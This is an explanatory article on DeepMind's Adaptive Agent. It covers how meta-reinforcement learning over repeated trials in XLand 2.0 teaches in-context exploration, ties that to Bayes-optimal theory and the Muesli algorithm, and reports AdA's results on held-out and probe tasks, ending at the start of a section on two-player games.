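# In-Context Exploration and Hypothesis Refinement in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

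## What is the Adaptive Agent, and what kind of problem was it trained on?

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a neural network that controls an avatar in simulated 3D worlds, which it sees from the avatar's point of view. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, presented it in January 2023. In each task, AdA tries to achieve a stated goal, such as holding a black cube. Often there is no black cube at the start, so AdA has to make one by bringing other objects together. The rules for doing this differ from task to task, and AdA may not be able to see them. It gets several tries at a task, over which it tends to find a combination that works and then carry it out faster. During these tries, only the contents of its memory change, while the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed.

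Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) claim in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that such an agent adapts to new 3D problems as quickly as humans do. The significance of this claim depends on what the problems were and how the agent encountered them in training.

### From first attempts to repeated attempts

AdA's tasks come from an extended version of XLand, a generator of 3D worlds and games that DeepMind had built two years earlier. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in the original XLand and reported mostly on their zero-shot behaviour, meaning what an agent does on its first attempt at a game it has never played. One agent had trained on 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, and could still play a version of it. During each two-minute attempt, the agents showed some trial and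 error, moving things about until they reached a rewarding state, but they had no second attempt in which to use what they found. To make an agent better at one new task, Stooke and colleagues used ordinary learning, updating its weights with further training on that task for 100 million steps, or about half an hour of computing.

Bauer and colleagues judge AdA by how much it improves across attempts at an unseen task. They still measure its zero-shot score, but they also give it more and more attempts at the same task and measure how well it does in the last one (its few-shot performance). They argue that any agent with finite computing power will meet some tasks that it cannot solve by generalising from past experience but could solve by learning quickly from feedback. Earlier agents that learned this way had limited success where rewards are rare and the tasks are many and varied, as they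 are in XLand.

### Reinforcement learning, and learning to learn

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities of actions. In AdA's case the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, the agent learns to maximise

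$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over time, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

In XLand, unlike in chess and most other textbook examples, the agent can't see everything that matters. An object may be behind a wall or on a plateau above the avatar, and the rules that govern the objects may be hidden too. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Two situations that look the same can require different actions, so the agent has to remember what it saw and did earlier.

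Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) also uses that memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task produces a policy for that task, whereas a meta-RL agent trains on a great many tasks and gets several tries at each, keeping its memory between tries. Its weights change slowly, over billions of training steps. Its memory changes at every step, and the agent loses it when moving on to another task. There are far too many tasks for the weights to realistically store a solution to each, but they can store a way of using early tries to do better in later ones, which still works after training ends. This improvement with fixed weights is called in-context adaptation.

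Three terms describe how the tries fit together:

- A **trial** is one timed attempt at a task. It lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second and the agent observes every fourth frame, so a trial comes to between 75 and 300 steps. Only the clock ends a trial. A player who reaches the goal early keeps playing.
- An **episode** is a run of trials on the same task. After each trial the world goes back to its starting state, with every object in its old place, and only the direction in which the avatar faces is random. The agent's memory carries over. It resets when the episode ends.
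- The letter ***k*** stands for the number of trials in an episode. In standard training *k* ranged from 1 to 6. In the standard tests it went up to 13, so some test episodes were more than twice as long as any that the agent had trained on.

At 40 seconds a trial, an episode of six trials takes four minutes and one of thirteen takes just under nine, which is why DeepMind speaks of a human timescale. (Readers who go on to the older literature should know that an influential paper by Duan and colleagues uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round, as Bauer and colleagues point out.)

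### Goals and production rules

The extended environment is XLand 2.0. Each task combines a world, a game and, if the task is for two players, a co-player. The world consists of the terrain, which may include ramps, plateaus and one-way drops, as well as the objects and the players' starting positions. Objects come in four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and wall) and three colours (black, purple and yellow). The game consists of a goal and a set of production rules.

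A goal is a predicate, a statement about the world that is either true or false at any moment. There are only a few kinds of predicate. Two objects can be touching, or near each other, which means at most a metre apart. A player can hold an object. One thing can "see" another, which for two objects means that nothing blocks the line between them. Any of these predicates can be negated, so a goal may be for a black sphere and a yellow sphere *not* to see each other.

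The player receives reward on every frame in which the goal holds, and none otherwise. Partial progress gives no reward, so a player who has completed three of four necessary steps has the same reward as one who stood still. Reaching the goal sooner gives more reward. In a 40-second trial, a player who picks up the black cube after 10 seconds and keeps hold of it collects three times as much as one who gets it after 30. The agent can therefore still improve after it has found a solution, and a score that rises over several trials can reflect a faster route as well as a newly discovered rule.

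Production rules are what XLand 2.0 adds to the original. Each has a condition, which is again a predicate, and a list of objects called spawns. As soon as the condition is true, the objects named in it vanish and the spawns appear. Under the rule

`near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube`

a yellow sphere that comes within a metre of a black cube disappears together with the cube, and a purple cube and a new black cube take their place. The list of spawns can be empty, in which case the rule simply destroys things. In the original XLand, tasks differed in their terrain, goals and co-players, but objects behaved in much the same way everywhere. With production rules the behaviour of the objects becomes part of what varies, and a player can no longer assume that what happened when two objects met in one task will happen in the next. To compensate, perhaps, goals became simpler.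 The older goals could join several predicates with "and" and "or", while those in XLand 2.0 contain just one.

A player may see a rule in full, in part or not at all. A simpler rule that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube can show the three ways of hiding information. The notation for the hidden relation is only illustrative.

| What is hidden | What the player has to go on |
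|---|---|
| Nothing | `near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube` |
| The whole rule | A rule exists |
| An object | `near(?1, black cube) → purple cube` |
| The relation in the condition | `?relation1(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube` |

A hidden object is hidden in all the rules of the game at once, and it keeps the same number wherever it occurs. That numbering can give a good deal away. Bauer and colleagues work through a task in which the player must hold a black cube and has these two rules to go on:

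`touching(?1, ?2) → black cube`
`touching(?3, ?2) →`

Before moving, the player knows that one pair of objects makes the cube, that another pair destroys itself, and that one object belongs to both pairs. The player doesn't know which object that is. In the harder version of the same task, both rules are fully hidden, and the player has to experiment even to learn that a harmful pair exists. AdA can always see the goal but may have to discover how to achieve it.

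### How the generator builds a task

Nobody wrote the training tasks by hand. A program generated them, and for a single-player game it worked roughly as follows.

The program first picked a random goal, consisting of a predicate, possibly negated, and two things for it to apply to. It then picked a number of steps from 1 to 4 and added that many production rules, which the player has to trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. Next, it put the objects needed by the first rule into the world, along with up to ten distractors, which are objects that play no part in the chain or the goal. It then added dead ends, which are production rules whose conditions involve distractors or objects that the chain needs, but which only produce distractors. Finally, it drew a random hiding mask, which determines which parts of the game's rules are hidden and how.

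An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Let the goal be to hold a black cube, and let the chain have two steps:

`touching(yellow pyramid, purple sphere) → yellow cube, purple cube`
`near(yellow cube, purple cube) → black cube`

The world starts with a yellow pyramid, a purple sphere and some distractors, among them a black sphere. Add one dead end:

`near(purple sphere, black sphere) → black pyramid`

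Without that last rule, a player could do quite well by ignoring the question of how the task works. It could carry every object to every other object, and sooner or later it would run through the chain, at no cost except time. The dead end makes this habit expensive. A player who merely walks past the black sphere with the purple sphere in hand may come within a metre of it, and then both are gone. The world held only one purple sphere, so no black cube can come into being and no reward is possible for the rest of the trial. Bauer and colleagues included dead ends in the training games for exactly this purpose, to create pressure against triggering every rule indiscriminately. (Some worlds contain spare copies of an object, and there a dead end need not be fatal.)

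The damage lasts only until the trial ends. In the next trial, the purple sphere is back where it was, and the agent's memory still contains what happened to it. A mistake that ruins one trial can therefore help in later ones, if the agent has learned to use that memory.

Four of the test tasks that the DeepMind team later wrote by hand look identical to AdA at the first step, because they use the same world, the same objects and the same number of fully hidden rules. Bauer and colleagues call them the "Same signature" tasks on their project page. In one, bringing together two objects of the same colour is enough to make the goal object. Another requires the player to trigger all three rules. In a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the fourth, the player must destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, because the sphere would otherwise destroy it. No fixed plan is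 right for all four, so however well an agent generalises from its training, it has to interact with the world to find out which task it is in.

To make a two-player game, the generator took a single-player game and randomly replaced some mentions of the first player in the goal or rules with the second. Both players received the same goal, so these games were fully cooperative. But each player had its own hiding mask, so one might see a rule that the other could not.

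The language of goals and rules allows at least 10<sup>40</sup> different tasks, by a cautious estimate. DeepMind sampled its training tasks in advance. The main single-player pool held 25 billion tasks, made by combining each of 50,000 worlds with each of 500,000 games, which is still far more games than an agent could usefully memorise one by one. An automatic curriculum then chose which tasks from the pool the agent trained on.

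### What the agent observes

AdA receives a colour image of its world, 72 by 96 pixels in size, and a few readings from the avatar's hand: whether it is holding something, how far away the object is and how much force the hand exerts on it. The goal is encoded as six numbers, which represent the relation, whether it is negated, and the shapes and colours of the objects involved. The production rules are encoded in a similar way, with room for up to 16 rules and special values that mark the hidden parts. AdA receives no text, and no information about which task it is facing beyond what it can learn from the goal, the rules and the image.

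At each step the agent also receives its previous action and the reward it has just earned. The earlier XLand agents did not observe the reward. It matters more for AdA, because a record of actions and rewards lets an agent with memory work out which of its attempts worked. AdA also receives the time left in the current trial, the time until the last trial begins, and the number of trials remaining, which is exact up to five and given as "more than five" above that. With this information, an agent could in principle take more risks early in a long episode than in an episode of one trial.

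### The two main agents

"AdA" refers to two main agents. The single-player agent has 353 million parameters (adjustable weights), of which 169 million are in its Transformer, the part of the network that looks back over past observations. It trained for 100 billion steps. If each step is one decision, at seven and a half decisions a second, that is about 420 years of play. The two-player agent has 533 million parameters, 265 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 70 billion steps on an even mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. Its partners in the cooperative tasks were earlier snapshots of itself and, at the start, a policy that acted at random.

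The single-player run took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, which are processors built for machine learning. One week went to training a smaller teacher agent, which AdA learned to imitate at the start of its own training, and four went to training AdA itself. AdA's performance had not levelled off when training ended.

Bauer and colleagues report scaling their method to more than 500 million parameters. The resulting two-player agent was, to their knowledge, the largest model trained from scratch with reinforcement learning at the time. DeepMind's comparison with human players used single-player tasks and a smaller agent, with 353 million parameters.

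## Why can reward over repeated trials teach an agent to explore?

AdA's reward depends only on the goal, so the agent receives nothing for discovering that two spheres turn into a cube or for visiting a part of the world it has not seen. Some reinforcement learning methods reward such discoveries by adding a curiosity bonus whenever the agent encounters something new. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes no such bonus for AdA, so the agent has to learn to explore from the goal reward alone.

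Training adds up reward over the whole episode, and the agent's memory also lasts that long, so reward in trial 5 counts in favour of an action in trial 1. Suppose that in trial 1 the avatar happens to carry a yellow sphere past a black cube, and the purple cube that the goal asks for appears. The agent can use its memory of this to head straight for the same two objects in the remaining trials. The episode then ends with more reward than one in which the avatar only wandered about, and training makes the actions that led there more likely. The right pair of objects differs from task to task, so no particular pair gains much from these updates. Training instead reinforces a strategy that helps across tasks, in which the agent tries pairs of objects it has not tried before and then repeats what worked.

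Whether reward over repeated trials teaches an agent to explore depends on the discount factor as well as on memory. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, reward that arrives 300 steps later, the length of the longest trials, keeps only 5% of its weight, so a discovery is worth little beyond the current trial. With 0.999, it keeps 74%. A discovery also brings later reward only if the agent uses it, so the agent has to learn to explore and to use what it finds in tandem. Early in training, it finds rewarding behavior by chance, which it can learn to repeat. Once it repeats its finds reliably, each new one leads to more reward.

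### Three spheres

A simplified version of "3 spheres jumbled", one of DeepMind's hand-written probe tasks, is small enough to work out on paper. Only one of three spheres gives reward, and it is chosen at random at the start of each episode. An episode has three trials, and the avatar has time to reach one sphere per trial. The table gives the probability of success for three hypothetical agents.

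| What the agent remembers | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| The last trial only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1.83 |
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

All three have to guess in trial 1. An agent that remembers every failure goes back to the same sphere if it gave a reward and otherwise tries one of the other two, so its chance in trial 2 is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By trial 3 it has either found the right sphere or ruled out the other two, so it always succeeds. The agent that remembers only the last trial fails in trial 2 a third of the time, and then can't tell which of the two remaining spheres it tried in trial 1. If it picks between them at random, its chance in trial 3 is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The agent without memory could use the clock to visit a different sphere in each trial. It would find the right one once,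 but it wouldn't know to go back to it.

After a wrong first guess, the agent with full memory has two trials left. If it returns to the same sphere, it fails in trial 2 and has an even chance in trial 3, for an average of 0.5 successes. If it tries another sphere, it has an even chance in trial 2 and is certain to succeed in trial 3 whatever happens in trial 2, for an average of 1.5. After a correct first guess, staying with that sphere yields 2 successes and switching yields at most 1. Training on the summed reward will therefore favour switching after a failure and staying after a success, although the reward has no term for exploring.

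An agent that follows a fixed routine, trying the spheres from left to right, one per trial, and staying with the one that gives a reward, succeeds with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the first three trials. An agent that tracks how likely each sphere is to be the rewarding one gets the same scores. The routine requires memory of only the last trial, because a failure at the middle sphere implies an earlier failure at the left one. Scores on a task like this therefore cannot show whether an agent weighs up possibilities or follows a routine. Answering that question for AdA requires other evidence, which comes later.

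### RL² and the informative arm

Two groups published this way of training in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a standard, slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The name refers to a second, fast learning process that the hidden state was meant to carry out. At each step the network received its last action, the reward, and a flag for the end of an attempt. Like AdA's memory, the hidden state lasted through all attempts at one problem, and training maximised the total reward from those attempts. AdA follows the same scheme with a Transformer instead of the recurrent network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that follows this line of work up to AdA, describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective, because the sooner the agent knows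 the problem, the more reward it can collect in the remaining attempts.

Duan and colleagues tested this by comparing RL² with methods designed by people. One of these methods added a bonus for rarely tried states and actions, while RL² had no such bonus. On small random decision problems with ten states, RL² collected more reward than that method over 10 attempts (156 against 150) but slightly less over 100 (1,914 against 1,935). They also tested RL² in mazes that the agent saw as images, with a target in an unknown place. The best strategy there is to search efficiently in the first attempt and go straight to the target afterwards, and the trained agent did use what it had seen in earlier attempts.

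Duan and colleagues' results on multi-armed bandits are less encouraging. A bandit is a row of levers, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and the player has a limited number of pulls. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² did as well as the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for an endless version of the game. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random pulls. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that method's results. So the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

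At DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks in much the same way. They included a case that separates exploring from going after the best immediate reward. With the three spheres the two coincide, since an untried sphere is also the best bet for the current trial. Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls in which they come apart. One arm, in a new place each time, pays 5, and nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount gives away where the 5 is: a payout of 0.2 means the second arm. On the first pull this informative arm is the worst choice, with an expected 0.55 against 1.4 for any other. But a player who pulls it once and then takes the 5 four times gets 20.55 on average, while one who searches through the other arms gets 11. The trained agent pulled the informative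 arm first and then exploited what it had learned. (AdA's tasks contain such conflicts too, and how it handles them is a matter for later.)

Wang and colleagues also found that agents explore in ways that fit their training tasks. Some agents trained on pairs of arms with linked payouts, where one arm pays with probability *p* and the other with 1 − *p*, so pulling either arm gives information about both. These agents did well on other linked pairs, but on unlinked pairs they did worse than agents trained on unlinked pairs. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

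### Beliefs and the value of information

How well could an agent possibly do, if it knew how common each kind of task was but not which one it was facing? Bayesian decision theory has an exact answer. Let $m$ stand for a task, and let the prior $p(m)$ be the probability of meeting it. As the agent gathers experience, some tasks become more likely and others drop out. The belief $b(m)$ is the probability of task $m$ given the history so far. At the start of an episode it equals the prior. Assume for the moment that the agent can see the full state $s$ of the world. When it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

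$$b'(m) = \frac{b(m)\, p_m(s', r \mid s, a)}{\sum_{m'} b(m')\, p_{m'}(s', r \mid s, a)}.$$

Tasks that made the outcome likely gain probability, and tasks that ruled it out fall to zero. The best achievable value with $n$ steps left in the episode then depends on the state and the belief together:

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \sum_m b(m) \sum_{s', r} p_m(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma V_{n-1}(s', b')\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

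A policy that always takes the maximising action is called Bayes-adaptive, or Bayes-optimal. The formula has no separate term for information, but information still matters because the next value depends on $b'$, and a sharper belief allows better choices later. Information matters little when few steps remain, and not at all on the last step.

In the three-sphere example, each trial counts as one step and rewards are not discounted. The agent's belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After one failure it becomes (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the expected total reward from the two remaining trials is 1.5. After a second failure it becomes (0, 0, 1), and the expected reward from the last trial is 1. The expected total at the start is 2, because the agent has a 1/3 chance of getting 1 now and 2 later, and a 2/3 chance of getting 0 now and an expected 1.5 later.

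In XLand, much of the state is also hidden, so a belief would have to cover what is behind the walls as well as the production rules. There are far too many possibilities to list. The Bayes-adaptive account of AdA therefore claims only that its memory holds some summary of the history that serves the same purpose as an explicit table of probabilities.

### How close trained agents come to the optimum

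Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why meta-RL should push a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour without anyone building Bayes' rule into it. Training repeatedly draws a task at random, lets the network act and scores the result. The network receives only the history, never the identity of the task. Different tasks can produce the same history, and over many repetitions the share of cases in which each task produced it matches the probability given by Bayes' rule. The response with the highest average score after that history is therefore the Bayes-optimal one, and a network that truly maximises its average score has to give it.

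The simplest illustration from Ortega and colleagues is a coin with an unknown bias. A perfect predictor needs to keep only two counts, of heads and of tails, and after $t$ tosses with $h$ heads it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(t+2)$. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When plotted, the network's memory states formed a grid very similar to that of the two counts.

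The argument assumes that the network can represent the best strategy and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Training is also harder for an agent than for a predictor of coin tosses, because the agent's data depend on its own behaviour. It has to improve its policy while gathering data with a policy that is not yet good. Nor does the argument cover sequences longer than those in training, such as AdA's longest test episodes, where performance depends on how the network generalises.

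*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on tasks with a computable optimum. Ten were prediction tasks, such as coin flips and dice rolls, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent, and separate training runs produced nearly the same policy.

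Mikulik and colleagues then trained a small network to translate memory states between the trained network and the optimal agent. Translation from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well, but translation in the other direction was sometimes inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the trained networks store more than they need. For example, the optimal agent treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same because they lead to the same prediction, but a network may keep them apart. In the bandit results, even untrained networks had memory states that matched the optimal agent's fairly closely. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, so a match between states is weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

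Bauer and colleagues cite both works for the claim that memory-based agents can learn Bayes-optimal strategies. The works support that claim, but they don't show that AdA has learned such a strategy. Mikulik and colleagues note that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it. AdA's training had not converged, since performance was still rising when it ended. An episode of six 40-second trials takes 1,800 steps, compared with 20 in the bandit tasks, and no one can compute the optimal policy for XLand to compare with AdA's. The curriculum also kept changing which tasks AdA met, so it is unclear which prior its behaviour should be optimal for.

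Training can fall short even in settings far simpler than AdA's, as Duan and colleagues found in bandit problems with 50 arms. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find out which of two pictures carried a reward and then keep choosing it. Even with the best settings and the better of two network designs, the agent learned to do this perfectly in only 43% of training runs. It seems safest to say that training pushes AdA toward the Bayes-adaptive policy, and to leave open how close AdA got.

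Being Bayes-optimal would not make an agent careful either because, as *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out, such an agent maximizes only its average return. It values a gamble that ruins every second trial as highly as a safe option with the same average. It also relies entirely on its prior, so it acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew exactly how uncertain they were. The same paper reports changes to meta-training that, in simple decision experiments, made agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Bauer and colleagues report no such changes for AdA.

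### How the reward changes AdA's weights

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, introduced the algorithm that turns all this reward into changes of AdA's weights. It works with a learned model, which in AdA is a small recurrent network attached to the Transformer. At each step $t$ of recorded experience, the Transformer condenses the history into a list of numbers. The model starts from there and runs four steps ahead. For the current step and each of the four that follow, it predicts the reward $\hat r$, the value $\hat v$ (the discounted reward still to come) and the probabilities of the agent's actions $\hat\pi$. Training reduces three losses:

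$$\mathcal{L}_r^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} (\hat r_i^t - r_{t+i})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_v^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} (\hat v_i^t - G_{t+i})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}^{t+i} \,\|\, \hat\pi_i^t\big).$$

The reward loss compares each predicted reward with the one that the agent received. The value loss compares each predicted value with a target $G$, which combines rewards from the recorded experience with the network's own estimates of what comes after. The policy loss uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to pull the predicted action probabilities towards an improved policy:

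$$\pi_{\mathrm{CMPO}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{prior}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(s,a), -c, c)\big).$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ is essentially the current policy, though AdA's version mixes in some of the older policy that collected the data and some purely random choice. The advantage, $\mathrm{adv}$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation, so the update raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers that of worse ones. Clipping limits the size of the change. With $c$ set to 1, as in Hessel and colleagues' own experiments, one step can multiply an action's weight by at most about 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Another loss, an ordinary policy gradient, trains the immediate action probabilities.

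Training credits exploration through the value estimates. Suppose the avatar brings two objects together in trial 1 and reveals a useful rule. If the network has learned that high reward tends to follow when its memory contains such a discovery, its value estimate rises immediately. The action then has a positive advantage, so training can reinforce it without tracing the reward back step by step from two trials later.

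Bauer and colleagues describe their method as model-based, but AdA doesn't use its model to plan when it acts. Its policy network maps the history directly to action probabilities. Hessel and colleagues distinguish three uses of a learned model: helping a network form good internal representations, supplying training targets, and planning the next action. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm, does all three, and searches through possible sequences of actions before each move. Muesli keeps the first two uses and drops the search. The model's four steps would in any case cover only about half a second of play, far too little to plan an experiment in one trial that would help in the next.

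The Transformer might still have learned some kind of look-ahead internally, but the presence of the model is not evidence of this, and behaviour that looks planned is not conclusive either. Wang and colleagues trained an agent that had no model on a two-step task that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and one of the places gives a reward much more often. If a reward follows a rare transition, a habitual agent repeats its first choice, while a planner switches to the choice that usually leads to the place where the reward was. The trained agent switched, as a planner would, but Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other possible explanations.

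## What does the agent do on unseen tasks, and is it as quick as people?

Training on repeated trials rewards an agent for trying things out early and using the results later. Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether AdA does this on unseen tasks by measuring its scores on 1,000 generated test tasks and watching how it behaved on hand-written probe tasks. They describe the probe task "Wrong pair disappears" in the most detail.

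### From a dead end to a faster solution

In "Wrong pair disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. The task is the harder version of the black-cube example from the first section, with both rules fully hidden. Objects A and B make the cube when they touch, while objects C and B destroy each other. Both rules use up B, so a player who brings C to B first can't make the cube in that trial. The terrain makes the task harder because it has drops that the avatar can't climb back up and it blocks much of the view.

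Bauer and colleagues illustrate AdA's behaviour with an episode of three 20-second trials. In trial 1, AdA carried objects around, hit the dead end and earned nothing. In trial 2, with that experience in its memory, it made the cube and earned a reward of 13. In trial 3, it did the same thing more efficiently and earned 16, which means it held the cube for longer. If these numbers are seconds, which would fit a 20-second trial, AdA had the cube after about 7 seconds in trial 2 and about 4 in trial 3.

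A single episode like this is weak evidence of clever behaviour. If A, B and C were the only objects in the world, trial 1 would have ruled out one of the three possible pairs. Of the other two, one makes the cube and the other only wastes time. An agent would therefore have a good chance of succeeding in trial 2 if it just avoided the pair that failed in trial 1, though it would have to remember trial 1 to do so.

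Bauer and colleagues ran AdA on this task for many episodes with different numbers of trials and averaged its results on the last trial of each episode. When AdA has only one or two trials, it tries out combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or the dead end. By the last of eight trials, it typically collects the right objects by a short route and combines them correctly. Its average reward rises because more episodes end with a solution and the solutions come sooner. The January 2023 version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports that AdA's performance after eight trials is close to that of an agent trained on the probe tasks themselves.

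Bauer and colleagues report seeing the same pattern on many other probe tasks, but their evidence is largely videos. Their project page has unedited recordings of full episodes, which they describe as showing "common behavioural patterns", though they warn that AdA doesn't behave this way in every episode. They also show tasks that they picked because AdA fails at them or barely improves. They don't report how often AdA repeats a fatal combination or how many trials it usually needs to find the right one. They call the behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", but the videos alone can't show whether that interpretation is right.

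### Four tasks that look the same

AdA trained on so many tasks that it might have learned to guess the solution from how a task looks. Certain goals, terrains and numbers of rules might often occur with certain combinations of objects. If so, AdA could perform well on a new task by making an educated guess instead of learning from its interactions with the task.

The four "Same signature" tasks rule this out. Their hidden rules differ, but at the first step all four produce the same history, apart from the direction the avatar faces, so AdA's action probabilities are also the same. AdA can treat the tasks differently only after something happens that distinguishes them.

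A strategy that works in one of these tasks can fail in another. A player who stops experimenting after finding the first useful rule does well in "match colours" but earns nothing in "three steps". A player who triggers every rule it can find, as "three steps" requires, will probably ruin the trial in "two dead ends". In "destroy to protect", the player needs the yellow cube, but the black sphere destroys it as soon as nothing blocks the line between the two objects. The player therefore has to get rid of the sphere first, by going near it.

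Bauer and colleagues consider "destroy to protect" very hard even for people, because it is difficult to notice what is happening. The cube may vanish while the player is looking elsewhere, along with the sphere that caused it to vanish. "Match colours" is much more forgiving, and they observed AdA trying different objects in that task to find out which rule to trigger.

Within a single trial, an agent could handle some of these differences by reacting to what it sees. If a yellow cube appears, it can pick it up without remembering anything. But the reset at the start of the next trial makes all four tasks look the same again, so an agent that then heads straight for the right objects in each task must be relying on its memory of earlier trials. Improvement over several trials is therefore a better test of learning than success in the first one, and Bauer and colleagues based their scoring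 on this improvement.

### How reward becomes a score

Raw rewards from different tasks aren't comparable. In the probe task "Don't act", the player earns reward from the first frame and only has to leave two objects alone. In "Crafting pyramid", the player has to combine eight objects into four, then two, then one before earning anything. Trials also differ in length, so an excellent player may earn less reward on one task than a poor player earns on another.

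To put all tasks on one scale, Bauer and colleagues estimated how much reward a player could possibly earn in one trial of each. They took a snapshot of AdA from after 40 billion steps of training and trained it further on the evaluation tasks themselves until it stopped improving, which took less than half a billion steps. This fine-tuned agent's best last-trial reward on a task became the yardstick for that task. AdA's score on task $m$ in an episode of $k$ trials is

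$$S_m(k) = \frac{R_m(k)}{\max_{k' \le 13} R^{\mathrm{ft}}_m(k')},$$

where $R_m(k)$ is the reward that AdA earns in trial $k$, the last one, and $R^{\mathrm{ft}}_m(k')$ is the fine-tuned agent's reward in the last of $k'$ trials. Suppose the fine-tuned agent earns at most 30 on some task. If AdA earns 6 in an episode of one trial and 24 in the last of thirteen, its scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Scores can go slightly above 1, either through noise or because AdA does better than the fine-tuned agent.

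AdA's scores vary considerably between runs of the same task, because it samples its actions from its policy and starts each trial facing a random direction. The standard deviation of the score in a single run was as high as 0.43. Bauer and colleagues therefore ran every combination of task and *k* 50 times and averaged the results, which reduced the maximum standard deviation to 0.06. A reduction of this size is expected, because averaging 50 independent runs divides the standard deviation by about seven.

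*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* mostly summarises AdA's scores across many tasks by their 20th percentile. A 20th-percentile score of 0.5 means that AdA scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. The 20th percentile rises only if AdA improves on tasks near the bottom of the range, whereas an average could also rise because AdA got better at tasks it was already good at.

A score of 1 means only that AdA did as well as a version of itself fine-tuned on the task, which may be well short of the best possible play. Even the fine-tuned agent fails on a few probe tasks that require using objects in unusual ways, so dividing by its reward is not very meaningful there. The average over 50 runs also combines how often the agent finds a solution with how quickly it carries it out. An average score of 0.5 could come from an agent that plays perfectly half the time and fails otherwise,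 or from one that always succeeds but takes too long.

The last-trial score is a good measure of how much an agent has learned by the end of an episode, but a poor measure of how much reward it missed in earlier trials. An agent that solves a task in trial 2 of 13 and repeats its solution eleven times gets the same score as one that earns nothing until trial 13. That difference would matter to someone who wanted to use such an agent, and it mattered in training, which rewarded AdA for every trial.

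### Results on the generated test tasks

The 1,000 test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues rejected any test task whose combination of goal and production rules also occurred in the training pool, and they used terrain that AdA had not seen. But AdA had already seen every shape, colour and type of rule, so these tasks measure how well it handles new combinations.

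Given only one trial, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the test tasks, though a moment of success at the end of the trial was enough to count. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks. Many of these probably had little to discover, because the generator hides rules at random and sometimes leaves most of the necessary information visible. AdA scored 0.04 or less on a fifth of the tasks.

With 13 trials, the 20th percentile rose to 0.61 and the share of tasks with a score above 0.8 rose to 72%. Of the 600 or so tasks on which AdA had not scored above 0.8 at the first attempt, it did so on a little over half when given more trials. It improved on more than 80% of all the tasks. The largest gain came from the second trial, but scores kept rising after that, including in episodes of 8 and 13 trials, which are longer than any in its training.

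These gains must come from AdA's memory, since nothing else carries over from one trial to the next. But AdA might improve so much only because it starts badly, if training on long episodes taught it to neglect the first trial.

Bauer and colleagues checked this by training another agent in exactly the same way, except that its episodes always had just one trial. That agent had no later trials to prepare for and could concentrate on doing well immediately. Its zero-shot performance was no better than AdA's. Learning to adapt had therefore cost AdA nothing on first attempts, and its later improvement started from as good a level as this kind of training could provide. (AdA's first-trial scores are also nearly the same whether it has one trial or eight, which raises questions about how deliberately it explores.)

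### Two players

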